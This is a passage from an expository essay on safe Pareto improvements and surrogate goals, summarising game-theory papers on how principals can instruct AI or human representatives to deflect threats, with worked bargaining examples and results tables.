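By default, Robot 1 steals, because stealing strictly dominates refraining. Robot 2 expects this and controls access. The robots still have to settle on a project, with the payoffs in the middle column at stake.

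Player 1 can improve on this unilaterally by publicly forbidding her robot to steal. Robot 2 then does better by leaving access free, so the possible payoffs are those in the right-hand column. In every row, both players do better there than in the middle column.

But the ban alone could change how the robots settle on a project. When Robot 1 steals, there is an equilibrium in which Robot 2 chooses Project 1 with probability 3/4. When Robot 1 refrains, that probability is 2/3, because Player 1's payoffs have a different pattern. Player 2 prefers Project 1 and might reasonably object. So Player 1 also gives her robot the old payoffs, so that it treats the four outcomes as worth 2, 1, 1 and 4 to her, although they are really worth 3, 3, 2 and 5. Player 2's payoffs in the right-hand column are those in the middle column plus 1. The two contests over the projects now have the same structure,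 and by the second assumption the robots will settle on the same pair of projects as before.

Bob's instruction works the same way. His agent acts on payoffs that aren't Bob's own, so Alice faces the same contest she would have faced anyway. Player 1 could also have committed herself more selfishly, by ordering her robot to work on the project she prefers, but Player 2 might then have responded with hostility.

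Player 1 couldn't change Player 2's payoffs, so she was lucky that they already matched. Bob has to arrange the match himself by choosing an act that would cost Alice as much as the ads would.

### Does it matter that everyone knows the clash is harmless?

Common knowledge causes trouble mainly for the second assumption. The commissions have orders to treat a clash between leaders as a war, but they know it isn't one. If this makes them bolder, the guarantee fails even though nobody fights. Suppose Aliceland would have backed down in the original game and let Bobbesia have the desert, for payoffs of 0 and 2. If Aliceland's commission now thinks a clash would be harmless and demands the desert too, the payoffs are 1 and 1, and Bobbesia is worse off than without the scheme.

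Basing the negotiators' commissions on the new payoffs removes part of the problem, since a clash then costs them as much as a war would have. But people also respond to features of a game that don't affect its payoffs. If two people win a prize only if they name the same side of a coin, they will usually both say heads, although both saying tails would win the same prize. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. Two games with identical payoffs can therefore go differently because their options have different names. A negotiator might find it natural to back down when the alternative is a war, but absurd when the alternative is an awkward meeting of two politicians.

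Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves raise the objection about focal points. They reply that where context matters, a full description of the game should include it as well as the strategies and payoffs. The second assumption then either doesn't apply or requires the principals to carry the context into the new game along with the strategies. They don't formalize context, and assume for the purposes of the paper that it doesn't affect the representatives' decisions.

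This protects the theorem by narrowing the cases it covers, but leaves open whether Bob's case is one of them. His two threats differ in context by design, because only one of them targets something he values. If his agent is an AI system or a person with ordinary feelings about which threats are worth giving in to, he has to study that agent to find out whether the difference matters.

Principals can make the assumption easier to satisfy by keeping the original labels. In another version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, the parliaments tell the commissions to play as if they were choosing between the two military strategies. If the moves they choose would lead to war, the commissions carry out one of the peaceful outcomes instead. They therefore think about the original problem throughout. But they have to cooperate in two rounds, first revealing their symbolic moves and then carrying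 out the corresponding outcome, and this extra coordination must not change the payoffs. It might do so in Chicken, because drivers win their friends' admiration by taking a real risk.

### Players who do have expectations

Principals often have opinions about how a negotiation will go, and each may expect to get the better deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) asks whether such principals would still want an SPI. In its model, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Players choose the program with the highest expected payoff given their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about what the other will submit.

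In their example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting in one of three slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, the two people don't meet and both get nothing. Each person may think the other's program will probably yield to a firm demand. Both then submit a program that insists on their own favourite slot, and they never meet.

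DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI as a way of transforming programs. A transformation *f* turns each player's program *p*ᵢ into a new program *f*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ). It is an SPI if, for every possible pair of programs *p*,

*U*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*(*p*)

for both players, and at least one player does strictly better for at least one pair. Here *U* stands for the players' payoffs when the programs run against each other.

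They construct such transformations by adding a renegotiation step. Each player keeps the program they would have submitted anyway as a default, and adds a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. The new program then works like this:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
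3. It checks whether both players' rules would replace that outcome with the same improvement.
4. If they would, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it plays what its default would have played against the other default.

In the meeting example, both rules could substitute the third slot whenever the people fail to agree. Each person would then get 1 instead of nothing.

This construction doesn't rely on the second assumption. The programs calculate what the defaults would have done, so nobody has to infer it from the resemblance between two games. However, both players have to submit suitable programs that the other can read, so Bob couldn't use the method without Alice's cooperation.

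DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player will always prefer some renegotiating program if players choose to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way, and if they are certain the other side won't punish renegotiation. Not punishing it means that where the two programs fail to renegotiate, the other program will treat theirs exactly as it would have treated their default. A player might fear losing bargaining power by appearing ready to compromise, but without punishment, adding renegotiation leaves them no worse off if it fails and can only help if it succeeds.

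DiGiovanni and colleagues defend the second condition by saying it would be implausible for players to respond differently to a program that behaves no differently towards them. That seems reasonable, but the condition plays a similar role for the people who write the programs as the second assumption does for the commissions. Both require the other side to bargain as it would have without the scheme.

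The players also have to agree on which improvement to make. Under similar assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least as far as the point where everyone gets their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. (An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.) In the meeting example, only the first two slots are efficient, and each person gets 1 from the one they like less. The third slot also gives each of them 1. Neither risks a worse deal by being willing to accept it, however hard they bargain for more.

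### How often an SPI is available

Principals can use an SPI only if they can find one. With only the two assumptions, deciding whether a game has an SPI is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for all large games. The substitute game also has to match the original exactly. If Aliceland had a second way to invade, with the same payoffs as the first whenever Bobbesia has an army, the two assumptions would no longer yield the SPI, because Aliceland would have three strategies in the original game and two in the substitute. Deriving the SPI would then require a further assumption that representatives ignore duplicate strategies.

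Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, measured how often different methods find an SPI in random two-player games. They generated 50,000 games for each size from three to nine strategies per player, with payoffs drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

One method gave the representatives new payoffs, as in the Demand Game. Others used token games, in which the players first commit to turning each combination of symbolic moves into real actions, then make those moves. The players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff or paying each other, depending on the symbolic moves.

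In one example, two players face a version of Chicken in which both get −9 if they both dare and 3 if they both swerve, while a lone darer gets 5 and the other player gets 1. The second player can also concede, a strictly dominated option that gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Neither player would expect the second to concede in ordinary play. But if the symbols come out as dare for the first player and swerve for the second, their commitments can require the second to concede and the first to transfer 3 to the second, which leaves them with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1.

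Every other outcome improves too, with each payoff halved and then increased by 2.5. If both choose the symbol for dare, each gets −2. The players keep this outcome bad so that the structure of the game stays the same. Since these are the players' real payoffs, nobody has to treat a harmless clash as a harmful one. But a clash still hurts the players, whereas a surrogate goal removes the harm completely if the agent acts as instructed.

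The table gives the share of all the random games in which each method found an SPI, and the share in which it could benefit only one player.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| New payoffs for the representatives | 6.4% | 0% |
| Agreement on a single fixed outcome | 7.5% | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Token game, with destruction of payoffs | 10.6% | 2.6% |
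| New payoffs for the representatives, with payments | 12.1% | 0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |

Payments make by far the biggest difference, although most of the SPIs that Sauerberg and Oesterheld found by combining payments with token games help only one player. Payments also give the players more to disagree about. In 8.4% of all games, both players could gain from a token game with payments but preferred different SPIs. With new payoffs for the representatives and no payments, this happened in only 0.2% of games. In nearly all the games where that method worked, both players had the same favourite SPI.

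The 6.4% is a poor guide to how often someone like Bob could use a surrogate goal, because he can search for a suitable substitute and instruct his agent about it, while a random game contains one only by luck. His scheme also benefits only him, since Alice expects $60 from either threat. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that, without token games, such one-sided SPIs require some payoffs to be exactly equal, which has no chance of happening when a computer draws them at random. Bob creates this equality deliberately by choosing his substitute.

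## Why would the threatener not punish the principal for using a substitute?

Bob's scheme saves him $600 and gives Alice nothing. She might try to stop him, for example by announcing that she will run the ads against anyone who gives an agent a surrogate goal. But running the ads costs her $100, so she has a reason to punish Bob only if she gains something by it.

### What Alice would be protecting

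Once Bob has made a firm commitment, punishing him can't undo it. Punishment can only discourage him from making another like it, or other people from copying him. Punishing him would also harm Alice, so she would do it only if the commitment makes her worse off.

A policy of never giving in does reduce the threatener's expected gain, from $60 to nothing, if she believes it. She makes no threats, because carrying one out would lose her $100. Suppose she could threaten nine other businesses on the same terms, and all of them will copy Bob if he gets away with it. If spending $100 on ads to punish him scares just two of the nine out of copying him, she keeps $120 in expected gain that she would otherwise have lost.

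If Bob never gives in, he loses nothing if Alice leaves him alone, but $1,000 if she runs the ads to punish him. With a surrogate goal, he expects to lose $120. He therefore does better with the surrogate goal if there is more than a 12% chance that she would punish him for never giving in.

The surrogate goal doesn't change the $60 Alice expects. She expects $60 from each of the nine businesses whether they all copy Bob or she frightens them out of it by punishing him, so the $100 she would spend on punishing him gains her nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues count it as an advantage of surrogate goals that they don't harm the other player, whereas a commitment never to give in does.

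Even if Alice knows exactly how little Bob minds burned money, she still gains nothing by punishing him for using a substitute.

### Hostile, neutral and friendly changes

Baumann calls a change to a target's goals threatener-hostile if it makes threatening that target less attractive, threatener-neutral if it leaves threats equally attractive, and threatener-friendly if it makes them more attractive. The table applies these terms to Bob's agent, assuming that Alice believes each change and threatens the substitute if it is worth at least as much to her as the ads.

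| Change to Bob's agent | Baumann's term | Alice's best expected gain | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | $60 | $720 |
| It never gives in to any threat | Threatener-hostile | $0 | $0, unless Alice punishes him |
| It treats the burning of $100 like the ads | Threatener-neutral | $60 | $120 |
| It treats the burning of $80 like the ads | Threatener-friendly | $72 | $120 |

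A substitute that costs Alice more than the ads is hostile only if Bob also tells his agent to stop giving in to the ad threat. Suppose the substitute required her to burn $150. Threatening that would be worth 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $150 = $30 to her, so she would ignore it and make the ad threat, which is worth $60. The surrogate goal only adds an option for her unless Bob's instruction makes the ad threat useless, leaving $30 as the best she can get.

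In Baumann's example of a friendly change, an extortionist may find it more attractive to threaten to make a platinum sphere, because death threats are illegal. He would then have no reason to punish his target for using the substitute. But Baumann advises against friendly changes too, because they help extortionists gain resources. They also attract new extortionists. Someone who would have to spend $65 on finding Bob and making the threat wouldn't do it for an expected gain of $60, but would for $72. Bob would then expect to lose $120 to a person who would otherwise have left him alone.

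Baumann therefore thinks a surrogate goal should be as close to neutral as possible. He allows that hostile measures, such as committing firmly never to give in or coming to care about punishing extortionists for its own sake, might be worth the risk of punishment. But he claims that a neutral surrogate goal prevents the worst outcome without giving anyone a motive to retaliate.

### What a punisher would have to attack

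Baumann argues that a surrogate goal doesn't deflect punishment for adopting it onto the substitute when the change is hostile. Suppose the frightened woman in his example is deciding whether to change her goals in a way that would make her harder to extort. An extortionist can't dissuade her by threatening to make platinum spheres, because she doesn't mind them yet, so he has to threaten her life. If she makes the change anyway and he carries out his threat, she suffers the harm that the change was meant to prevent.

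The same goes for Bob, who doesn't mind burned money before or after he instructs his agent. To deter him from giving an instruction, Alice has to threaten something he cares about, such as his business.

Baumann advises someone who wants to use hostile measures to adopt a neutral surrogate goal first, since nobody has a reason to punish that. She will then already dread the sphere when she considers the hostile measures, so an extortionist can try to deter her by threatening to make one.

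This advice works better for people who change their own goals than for people who delegate. Suppose Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal today and tomorrow considers a policy of never giving in. That decision is still his, so Alice still has to threaten his business to influence it. The surrogate goal would deflect the punishment only if he had also let the agent decide whether to adopt that policy.

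### Why not take everything?

A player who can make firm commitments might wonder why he should leave the other side anything. In what economists call a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other then chooses the best response to that commitment. If Alice responded this way, Bob should commit to never giving in, because she would see that threats were hopeless and leave him alone.

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss this objection to unilateral SPIs. In their game with the two robots, Player 1's more selfish option is to order her robot to work on the project she prefers. If Player 2 then responds as well as he can, she gets 5 and he gets only 3. If she had given no special instructions, the robots might have settled on his favourite project, which would have given him 4.

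Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this reasoning is right in many cases, but reply that a player often can't count on the others to make the best of a bad deal. Even players who can't make the detailed commitments that an SPI requires may be able to commit their representatives to retaliate against "commitment trickery" that leaves them worse off. Some may have done so long before the game began. Many people seem disposed by temperament to retaliate even when it harms them too, out of a sense of fairness and a desire for revenge. Others may want a reputation for resisting coercion.

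Alice can have reason to resist coercion by retaliating even though she is an extortionist, because her reasons don't depend on whether she deserves the $60. If people learn that she leaves them alone when they refuse to deal with her, everyone will refuse.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add that players benefit from a reputation for accepting SPIs. In the game with the robots, this is clearly true of Player 2, who gains 1 from the SPI whichever project the robots choose. It is less clear for Alice, who gets $60 with or without Bob's scheme. A reputation for accepting substitutes would help her only if people offered her substitutes better for her than the original threats.

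### What people do when someone makes them a bad offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer support their reply with the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

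People don't play this way in experiments. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. It left out studies that used hypothetical money, had groups as players, or allowed only a few possible offers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers.

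The rejection rate is low partly because proposers seldom make very low offers. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, most responders reject offers of 20% or less. It also points out that proposers may offer more because they fear rejection, not because they want to be fair. That would fit Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument well, since a selfish player would then have learned not to take everything.

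Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders rejected fewer offers when more money was at stake, but the share mattered far more to them than the total. Raising the total by 48% reduced rejections only as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. The rejection rate was about 13 percentage points higher in experiments where responders had to state in advance the lowest offer they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues think this method makes people pay more attention to fairness. If so, a threatener who decides her policy before she meets anyone may be less likely to accept unfair treatment than one who decides on the spot.

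The experiments are at best a rough guide to how companies, governments or AI systems would behave. Half of the 75 results came from games with $10 or less at stake. Still, the experiments make it hard to believe that people always choose their best response to whatever another player has committed to.

Rejections in the ultimatum game also cause a problem for surrogate goals. Many responders reject offers that would leave them with a gain, such as 20% of the money. They punish the proposer although he has not made them any worse off. The reason to expect that Alice would not retaliate against a surrogate goal was that she loses nothing by it, but these responders retaliate even though they lose nothing. Bob is also offering Alice less than those proposers offered, since she gets no share of his $600.

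### Can Alice demand a share?

Even if Alice isn't offended by the substitute, she may see a chance to make money, because she knows what Bob originally wanted. If she thought he dreaded burned money as much as negative ads, she would think he didn't care which she threatened. But she knows he doesn't mind the burning, so she can work out that he gains $600 when she switches to threatening that instead. So she tells him, "Pay me $200 up front, or I'll go on threatening the ads."

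If the two threats are exactly equal for Alice, she loses nothing by refusing to switch, since she expects $60 either way. Both she and Bob know that he would do better to pay, because his expected loss would be $120 + $200 = $320, compared with $720 if she threatens the ads.

The argument that Alice wouldn't punish Bob doesn't rule out her demanding a payment. Punishing him would require her to spend extra money on hurting him, but she can hold out for a payment just by doing what she would have done if he had never heard of surrogate goals.

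Bob can make it costly for her to hold out by choosing a substitute slightly better for her than the ads. If she has to burn only $80, for example, making that threat is worth $72 to her, so she loses $12 if she insists on threatening the ads. Baumann says in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an infinitesimal concession would be enough if neither side had private information about how attractive the two threats were.

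That is right if Alice simply picks whichever threat is worth more to her. If she can also bargain, a tiny concession may not be enough, because she may hope that Bob will pay. By holding out for $200, she risks losing $12. This is worthwhile for her if she thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that he will give in. (She could also ask for the $200 and then switch anyway when he refused, but if he expected that, he would refuse.)

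The $12 therefore works only if Bob also makes it clear that he won't pay. Once Alice is nearly certain of this, she chooses $72 over $60. If the threats were equal, she would be choosing between $60 and $60, and she would have no reason to switch even if she were certain that Bob would never pay.

Refusing to pay isn't a hostile move in Baumann's sense. Alice can still make at least $60 from Bob, so he hasn't taken anything from her. He only refuses to give her part of what he saves.

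The principal also has good reason to refuse to pay. If he pays $200 to anyone who agrees to threaten the burning, a threat against him is worth $260 to the person making it, and more people will make one. He expects to lose $320 per threat, so if the payments attract more than two and a quarter times as many threats, he will be worse off than if he had never used a surrogate goal. People who would never have run the ads can also ask for the money. To avoid overpaying, he would have to judge how likely each of them was to threaten him in the first place, and a surrogate goal was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

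A human threatener is less certain to be satisfied with $12. That is about 2% of what Bob saves, and most responders in the ultimatum game reject ten times that share. Refusing would also let Alice hurt Bob at little cost to herself. She would give up $12 to cost him $600, while a responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to cost the proposer $8. On the other hand, the money in the experiments belongs to neither player at first, whereas Bob's $600 is damage that Alice would have done to his business, so even she may not feel entitled to half of it.

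A company or an AI system that considers only the money would presumably accept the $12. Bob may have to offer more to a person who resents getting so little, although a better offer will also attract more threats.

### Choosing among several improvements

Bob and Alice face a version of what Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. A game may have several SPIs, and the players may disagree about which is best. In one example, the two countries that want the desert can replace a war with either the harmless clash between their leaders or a peaceful annexation by Aliceland. Both countries prefer either outcome to war, but Aliceland prefers the annexation and Bobbesia prefers the clash. If each insists on its favourite, they may get neither.

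For Alice and Bob, every payment between $0 and $600 gives a different SPI, at least if the payments don't attract new threats. Alice wants a large payment and Bob wants none. Payments caused the same kind of disagreement in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games.

Oesterheld and Conitzer admit the problem is real, but they think players can benefit from SPIs without solving it. A player can give a "dove-ish" instruction that accepts any SPI the other side demands, as long as that SPI can't be safely improved further. In bargaining games like the one over the desert, the best SPIs all remove the war, so even a player who concedes everything else can expect to be better off.

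This advice would help Bob much less. If he agreed to any SPI that Alice demanded, and she could name any sum, she could ask for $599 and leave him with $1 of his gain. Bobbesia can safely comply because it avoids a war under either SPI, and Aliceland can't make it give up everything it gains from peace.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't require anyone to be so compliant. In their method, each player's program specifies a set of acceptable outcomes to replace the result of a failed negotiation. If the two sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap that neither player could improve on without hurting the other. If they don't overlap, the original result stands. For example, if Bob would pay up to $200 and Alice would accept $50 or more, they could reach a deal without naming the same figure.

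Players will want to limit their generosity. If Alice expects Bob to accept any payment up to $200, she has a reason to remove everything below $200 from her own set. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore guarantee only that each player gets at least as much as in their least favourite efficient outcome. They let a program's set depend on the other player's program, so a player can add a modest compromise for opponents who would otherwise agree to nothing, without settling for it against opponents who would have agreed to something better.

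The guarantee helps in their example of the meeting, but it doesn't help Alice and Bob if they can divide the $600 in any way they like. Each person's least favourite efficient outcome is to get none of the $600, which is also what they get if they fail to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that their guarantee can't be strengthened in general, because players with conflicting interests may always hold beliefs that prevent them from doing better.

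Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that players might settle on an SPI that stands out. In a symmetric game, this would naturally be one that treats both sides alike. Alice and Bob's positions are not symmetric, and two different sums stand out. Alice can propose to split the gain equally, for $300 each. Bob can propose no payment, arguing that this leaves Alice with what she would have had anyway and gives nobody else a new reason to threaten him.

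## Will the threatener aim at the substitute or at the original target?

Bob's agent responds to both threats alike and both cost Alice the same, so each is worth $60 to her and she has no reason to choose the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that she might still threaten the ads. Her knowledge of Bob's original preferences can matter because, when she is otherwise indifferent, almost any consideration will decide her choice. If she has a slight grudge against him and knows that only the threat against the ads would hurt him if carried out, she will choose that one.

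### Two ways to break the tie

Bob can make the substitute slightly cheaper for Alice. If his agent responds to a threat to burn $99 as it would to a threat to buy $100 of ads, the cheaper threat is worth 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $99 = $60.60 to Alice, so she gains 60 cents by switching. The Center on Long-Term Risk gets a similar effect by having the agent care "slightly more" about the surrogate goal than about the original one.

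The discount makes the surrogate goal slightly threatener-friendly, so the two games no longer match exactly. When Alice threatens the ads, she gets $0 if she backs down, $300 if the agent pays and −$100 if she follows through. With the cheaper substitute, only the last payoff changes, to −$99. Oesterheld and Conitzer treat the games as having the same structure only if multiplying one set of payoffs by some number and adding a constant gives the other set. Here the constant has to be 0 because $0 stays $0, and the multiplier has to be 1 because $300 stays $300, so −$100 can't become −$99.

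Their assumption that representatives play matching games alike therefore doesn't cover this pair. Relying on a dollar not to change the outcome of a negotiation means assuming that people play *nearly* identical games nearly alike. The theorem doesn't establish this, though it would be odd if a dollar did change the outcome. For this reason, the Center calls this kind of surrogate goal an approximate SPI and allows that the threatener might raise her demand very slightly.

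The Center also suggests a larger discount to compensate a threatener who doubts the commitment. If Alice is 90% sure of it, she puts the chance of payment at 0.36, and the threat against the substitute is worth more than $60 to her only if the burning costs her less than $75. If she is only 50% sure, the chance is 0.2, and the threat would be worth only $60 even if the burning cost her nothing, so no discount could persuade her to switch to the substitute.

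Alternatively, Bob can leave the substitute at $100 and tell his agent to give in less readily when Alice threatens the ads. At the extreme, the agent always refuses, so that threat can only lose her $100, while threatening to burn money is still worth $60 to her. Her payoffs are then $0, $300 and −$100, exactly as in the original conflict, and the agent treats the burning as it used to treat the ads.

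The danger is that Alice may ignore the scheme. Oesterheld and colleagues mention incompetence as a possible reason, but she might also never consider her targets individually. Baumann gives the example of a fist fight, in which your opponent assumes a punch in the face will work because everybody dislikes being punched, without checking what you in particular dislike. If Alice threatens the ads out of habit and the agent always refuses, Bob loses $1,000, compared with an expected loss of $720 if he had left the agent unchanged.

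A smaller change exposes Bob to much less risk. Suppose the agent gives in to the ad threat with probability 0.39 instead of 0.4. Making that threat is then worth $56 to Alice, $4 less than threatening to burn money. If she makes it anyway, Bob's expected loss rises only from $720 to $727.

So the choice depends on which threateners Bob expects to face. A discount benefits threateners who understand the scheme and may attract more of them. Refusing the ads doesn't hurt Bob with those threateners, but it leaves him worse off with threateners who don't understand the scheme.

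### When Alice is unsure how the agent will respond

A discount of one dollar works only if Alice can compare the value of the two threats to within a dollar. Baumann's model in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* drops that assumption. As before, Alice threatens the surrogate goal only if E[*U*(*X*ₛ)] > E[*U*(*X*ᵢ)], where *X* is her estimate of a goal's vulnerability and *U* is her gain from threatening it.

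If *U* is linear, only the average estimates matter. In the running example, *U* is linear if vulnerability means the probability *p* that the agent gives in, since Alice's gain is then 400*p* − 100 dollars. She expects the same gain whether she is certain that *p* is 0.4 or has an uncertain forecast that averages 0.4.

Uncertainty itself matters when *U* is curved. Baumann supposes that both estimates are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, which is plausible if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. Let the logarithms have means *μ*ᵢ and *μ*ₛ and variances *σ*ᵢ² and *σ*ₛ², and let *U*(*x*) = *x*ᵃ for some positive *a*. When *a* is below 1, each further increase in vulnerability is worth less to Alice than the one before. For a lognormal *X*, the average of *X*ᵃ is exp(*aμ* + *a*²*σ*²/2). Taking logarithms on both sides and dividing by *a* turns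 the condition into

*μ*ₛ + *aσ*ₛ²/2 > *μ*ᵢ + *aσ*ᵢ²/2.

Suppose Alice knows exactly how vulnerable the original goal is (*σ*ᵢ = 0) but is unsure about the surrogate goal (*σ*ₛ = 1). If *a* = 0.5, she will threaten the surrogate goal only if her average estimate for it is at least 28% higher than for the original one. As *a* approaches 0, the required margin rises to 65%. If *a* = 2, she likes the gamble and would threaten the surrogate goal even if her average estimate for it were somewhat lower.

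Baumann also tries *U*(*x*) = 1 − 1/*x*, which suits a threatener for whom an almost invulnerable target would be a disaster. With the same variances, the surrogate goal then has to look 2.7 times as vulnerable on average. A target who meets this requirement gives up a lot of bargaining power. Baumann doubts that the target can do much to reduce *σ*ₛ, since it reflects the threatener's uncertainty. But he says it is unclear whether real threateners have utility functions that make the problem this severe.

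Common knowledge of Bob's preferences contributes to this problem. Everyone knows that a businessman dislikes bad publicity, so Alice can be fairly sure how his agent will respond to the ads, while she has little experience of agents that pay to stop people burning money. If she is cautious, she will prefer to threaten him with the ads. However, Bob is hurt here by her knowing that he minds the ads, rather than by her knowing that he is indifferent to the burning.

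### When Alice knows her own costs better than Bob does

Bob has to choose a substitute before he knows what Alice would lose by carrying out each threat. She may get a discount from an advertising agency, or her customers may think badly of her for running a smear campaign. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann warned that the substitute might seem the better thing to threaten given what the target knows, but be the worse one given what the threatener knows. She will then threaten the original goal. The target can guard against this by making the substitute more attractive to threaten, but he then gives up more bargaining power.

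*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this trade-off formally. The target can give in and pay *R*. If he refuses, the threatener can back down, which leaves both with 0, or carry out the threat, in which case the target loses *T* and the threatener gets *θ*. If everyone knew that *θ* was negative, nobody would believe the threat. But only the threatener knows *θ*, and it may be positive because following through improves her reputation. The target gives in if *R* is less than *T* times the probability that *θ* is at least 0.

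Now add a surrogate goal that the threatener fully believes in. Carrying out a threat gives her *θ*_O if she aimed at the original goal and *θ*_S if she aimed at the surrogate, so she aims at the surrogate whenever *θ*_S > *θ*_O. If *p* is the probability that she carries out her threat (in this model *p* no longer means the probability that the agent gives in), the target used to expect damage of *pT*. He now avoids that damage whenever she aims at the surrogate, so he gains

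*p* · *T* · P(*θ*_S > *θ*_O).

To find what he loses, Baumann treats the threat as a bargaining problem. Write *C* for the threatener's cost of following through, so that *θ* = −*C*, and let *α*, a number between 0 and 1, measure how credible the threat is. If the two sides fail to agree, the target expects −*αT* and the threatener −*αC*. A payment of *R* therefore makes the target better off by *αT* − *R* and the threatener by *αC* + *R*. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of how two people will split the benefit of a deal, picks the payment that maximizes the product of these two gains. Setting the derivative to zero gives

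*R* = *α*(*T* − *C*)/2.

Every dollar off the threatener's cost thus raises the payment by *α*/2 dollars. Since the surrogate goal lowers her cost only when she chooses to aim at it, the target's expected loss is

*α* · E[max(*θ*_S − *θ*_O, 0)]/2.

Baumann works this out for costs that follow a bell curve. To put his formulas into dollars, suppose *T* is $1,000, *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 1, which makes the loss as large as possible. Bob thinks the ads would cost Alice $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $10. He is equally unsure about the substitute's cost, and the two costs vary independently. The table shows what happens as Bob makes the substitute cheaper on average.

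| Average discount on the substitute | Chance that Alice aims at it | Damage Bob avoids | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $300 | $3 | $297 |
| $10 | 76% | $456 | $6 | $450 |
| $20 | 92% | $553 | $10 | $543 |
| $40 | 99.8% | $599 | $20 | $579 |
| $60 | Almost 100% | $600 | $30 | $570 |

With no discount, the scheme deflects only half the threats, because half the time the ads are cheaper for Alice than the substitute. A $1 discount would hardly change that. Bob does best with a discount of about $38, because raising it further would lose him more in bargaining than it would save him in damage. If the ads would hurt him less, the best discount is smaller; at $150 of damage, for example, it is about $26.

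Baumann concludes that a target can't make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small and still be confident of deflecting the threat. He adds that for some values of *T*, *p* and *α*, no surrogate goal may be worth adopting. With his bell curves, a sufficiently expensive substitute always brings some net gain, but the threatener would choose it so rarely that the gain could be negligible. When *T* is large, as in the cases that worry him most, the benefit can easily outweigh the loss. The calculation leaves out any new threateners the discount attracts, so Bob has a reason to stay somewhat below $38.

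Bob can also choose a substitute whose cost rises and falls with the cost of the original threat. Baumann noticed in 2017 that his platinum sphere does badly here, since advances in mining could make it cheap to produce, while heavy demand for platinum elsewhere could make it nearly impossible to produce. He suggested a rule that picks a different surrogate goal for each set of circumstances, so that threats stay equally attractive. Bob might tell his agent to mind Alice buying $100 of advertising space and leaving it blank. Any discount she gets from the agency would then apply to both threats. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two costs, an average discount of about $13 would deflect as many threats as $40 does in the table.

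This failure arises because Bob doesn't know Alice's costs, not because of what Alice knows about his preferences. If her costs were also common knowledge, a tiny discount would again be enough.

### Harms that Alice wants

All of this assumes that Alice would rather not carry out her threat. *extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, counts something as a true threat only if carrying it out would leave the extorter worse off than not doing so, and many harms don't meet that condition.

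In an earlier example, the ads won Alice $40 worth of Bob's customers, so running them cost her only $60. If Bob knew about the customers, he could still deflect that threat with a substitute costing slightly under $60. But if the customers are worth $130, running the ads leaves Alice $30 better off, so she has a reason to run them whatever the agent does. Even if she threatened to burn money, was refused and burned it, she would still want to run the ads the next day.

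Only the ads bring the threatener customers, but she can also improve her reputation by burning money, as long as the people watching know what she threatened.

Some harms are useful to a threatener because they stop the victim from doing something. Baumann points out that a punch may knock you unconscious, so you can't fight back. Even if you made it known that you disliked a light tap on the chest more than a punch, the tap couldn't knock you out, and Baumann thinks such side effects would be hard to simulate credibly. Likewise, the ads might leave Bob too poor to compete with Alice. In these cases, the substitute fails whether or not Alice knows how Bob feels about it, because she wants something that only the real harm provides.

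Alice's knowledge of Bob's original preferences does defeat the scheme in one case, when she acts out of spite. Suppose she enjoys making Bob suffer. If she thought the burning distressed him, she might enjoy that as much as running the ads. Since she knows he doesn't care about the burning, only the ads will satisfy her, however faithfully his agent responds to both threats. This is less of a problem for someone who changes her own goals. The woman in Baumann's example who fears the platinum sphere would actually suffer if it appeared, so an enemy who wanted her to suffer could make one instead.

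Spite would be an even bigger problem for another version of the idea. Baumann suggested a surrogate goal of preventing something the target originally *wanted*, so that carrying out the threat would do good. Bob's agent might, for example, dread Alice giving $100 to his favourite charity. Baumann considered this version particularly brittle. Any threatener who disliked Bob even slightly would have a reason not to target the surrogate goal.

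### Threatening both at once

Alice doesn't have to choose between the threats. She can announce that unless the agent pays, she will run the ads *and* burn $100.

The threatener can target both goals with no extra effort if the surrogate goal overlaps with the original one. In Baumann's example, someone who fears for her life adopts the surrogate goal of preventing murder, so a death threat applies to both goals. Bob should therefore pick an act that has nothing to do with his business. But the threatener can still combine unrelated acts in one threat, and Baumann notes that making the target care more about the surrogate goal doesn't rule this out, because the threatener may want to make the biggest threat she can.

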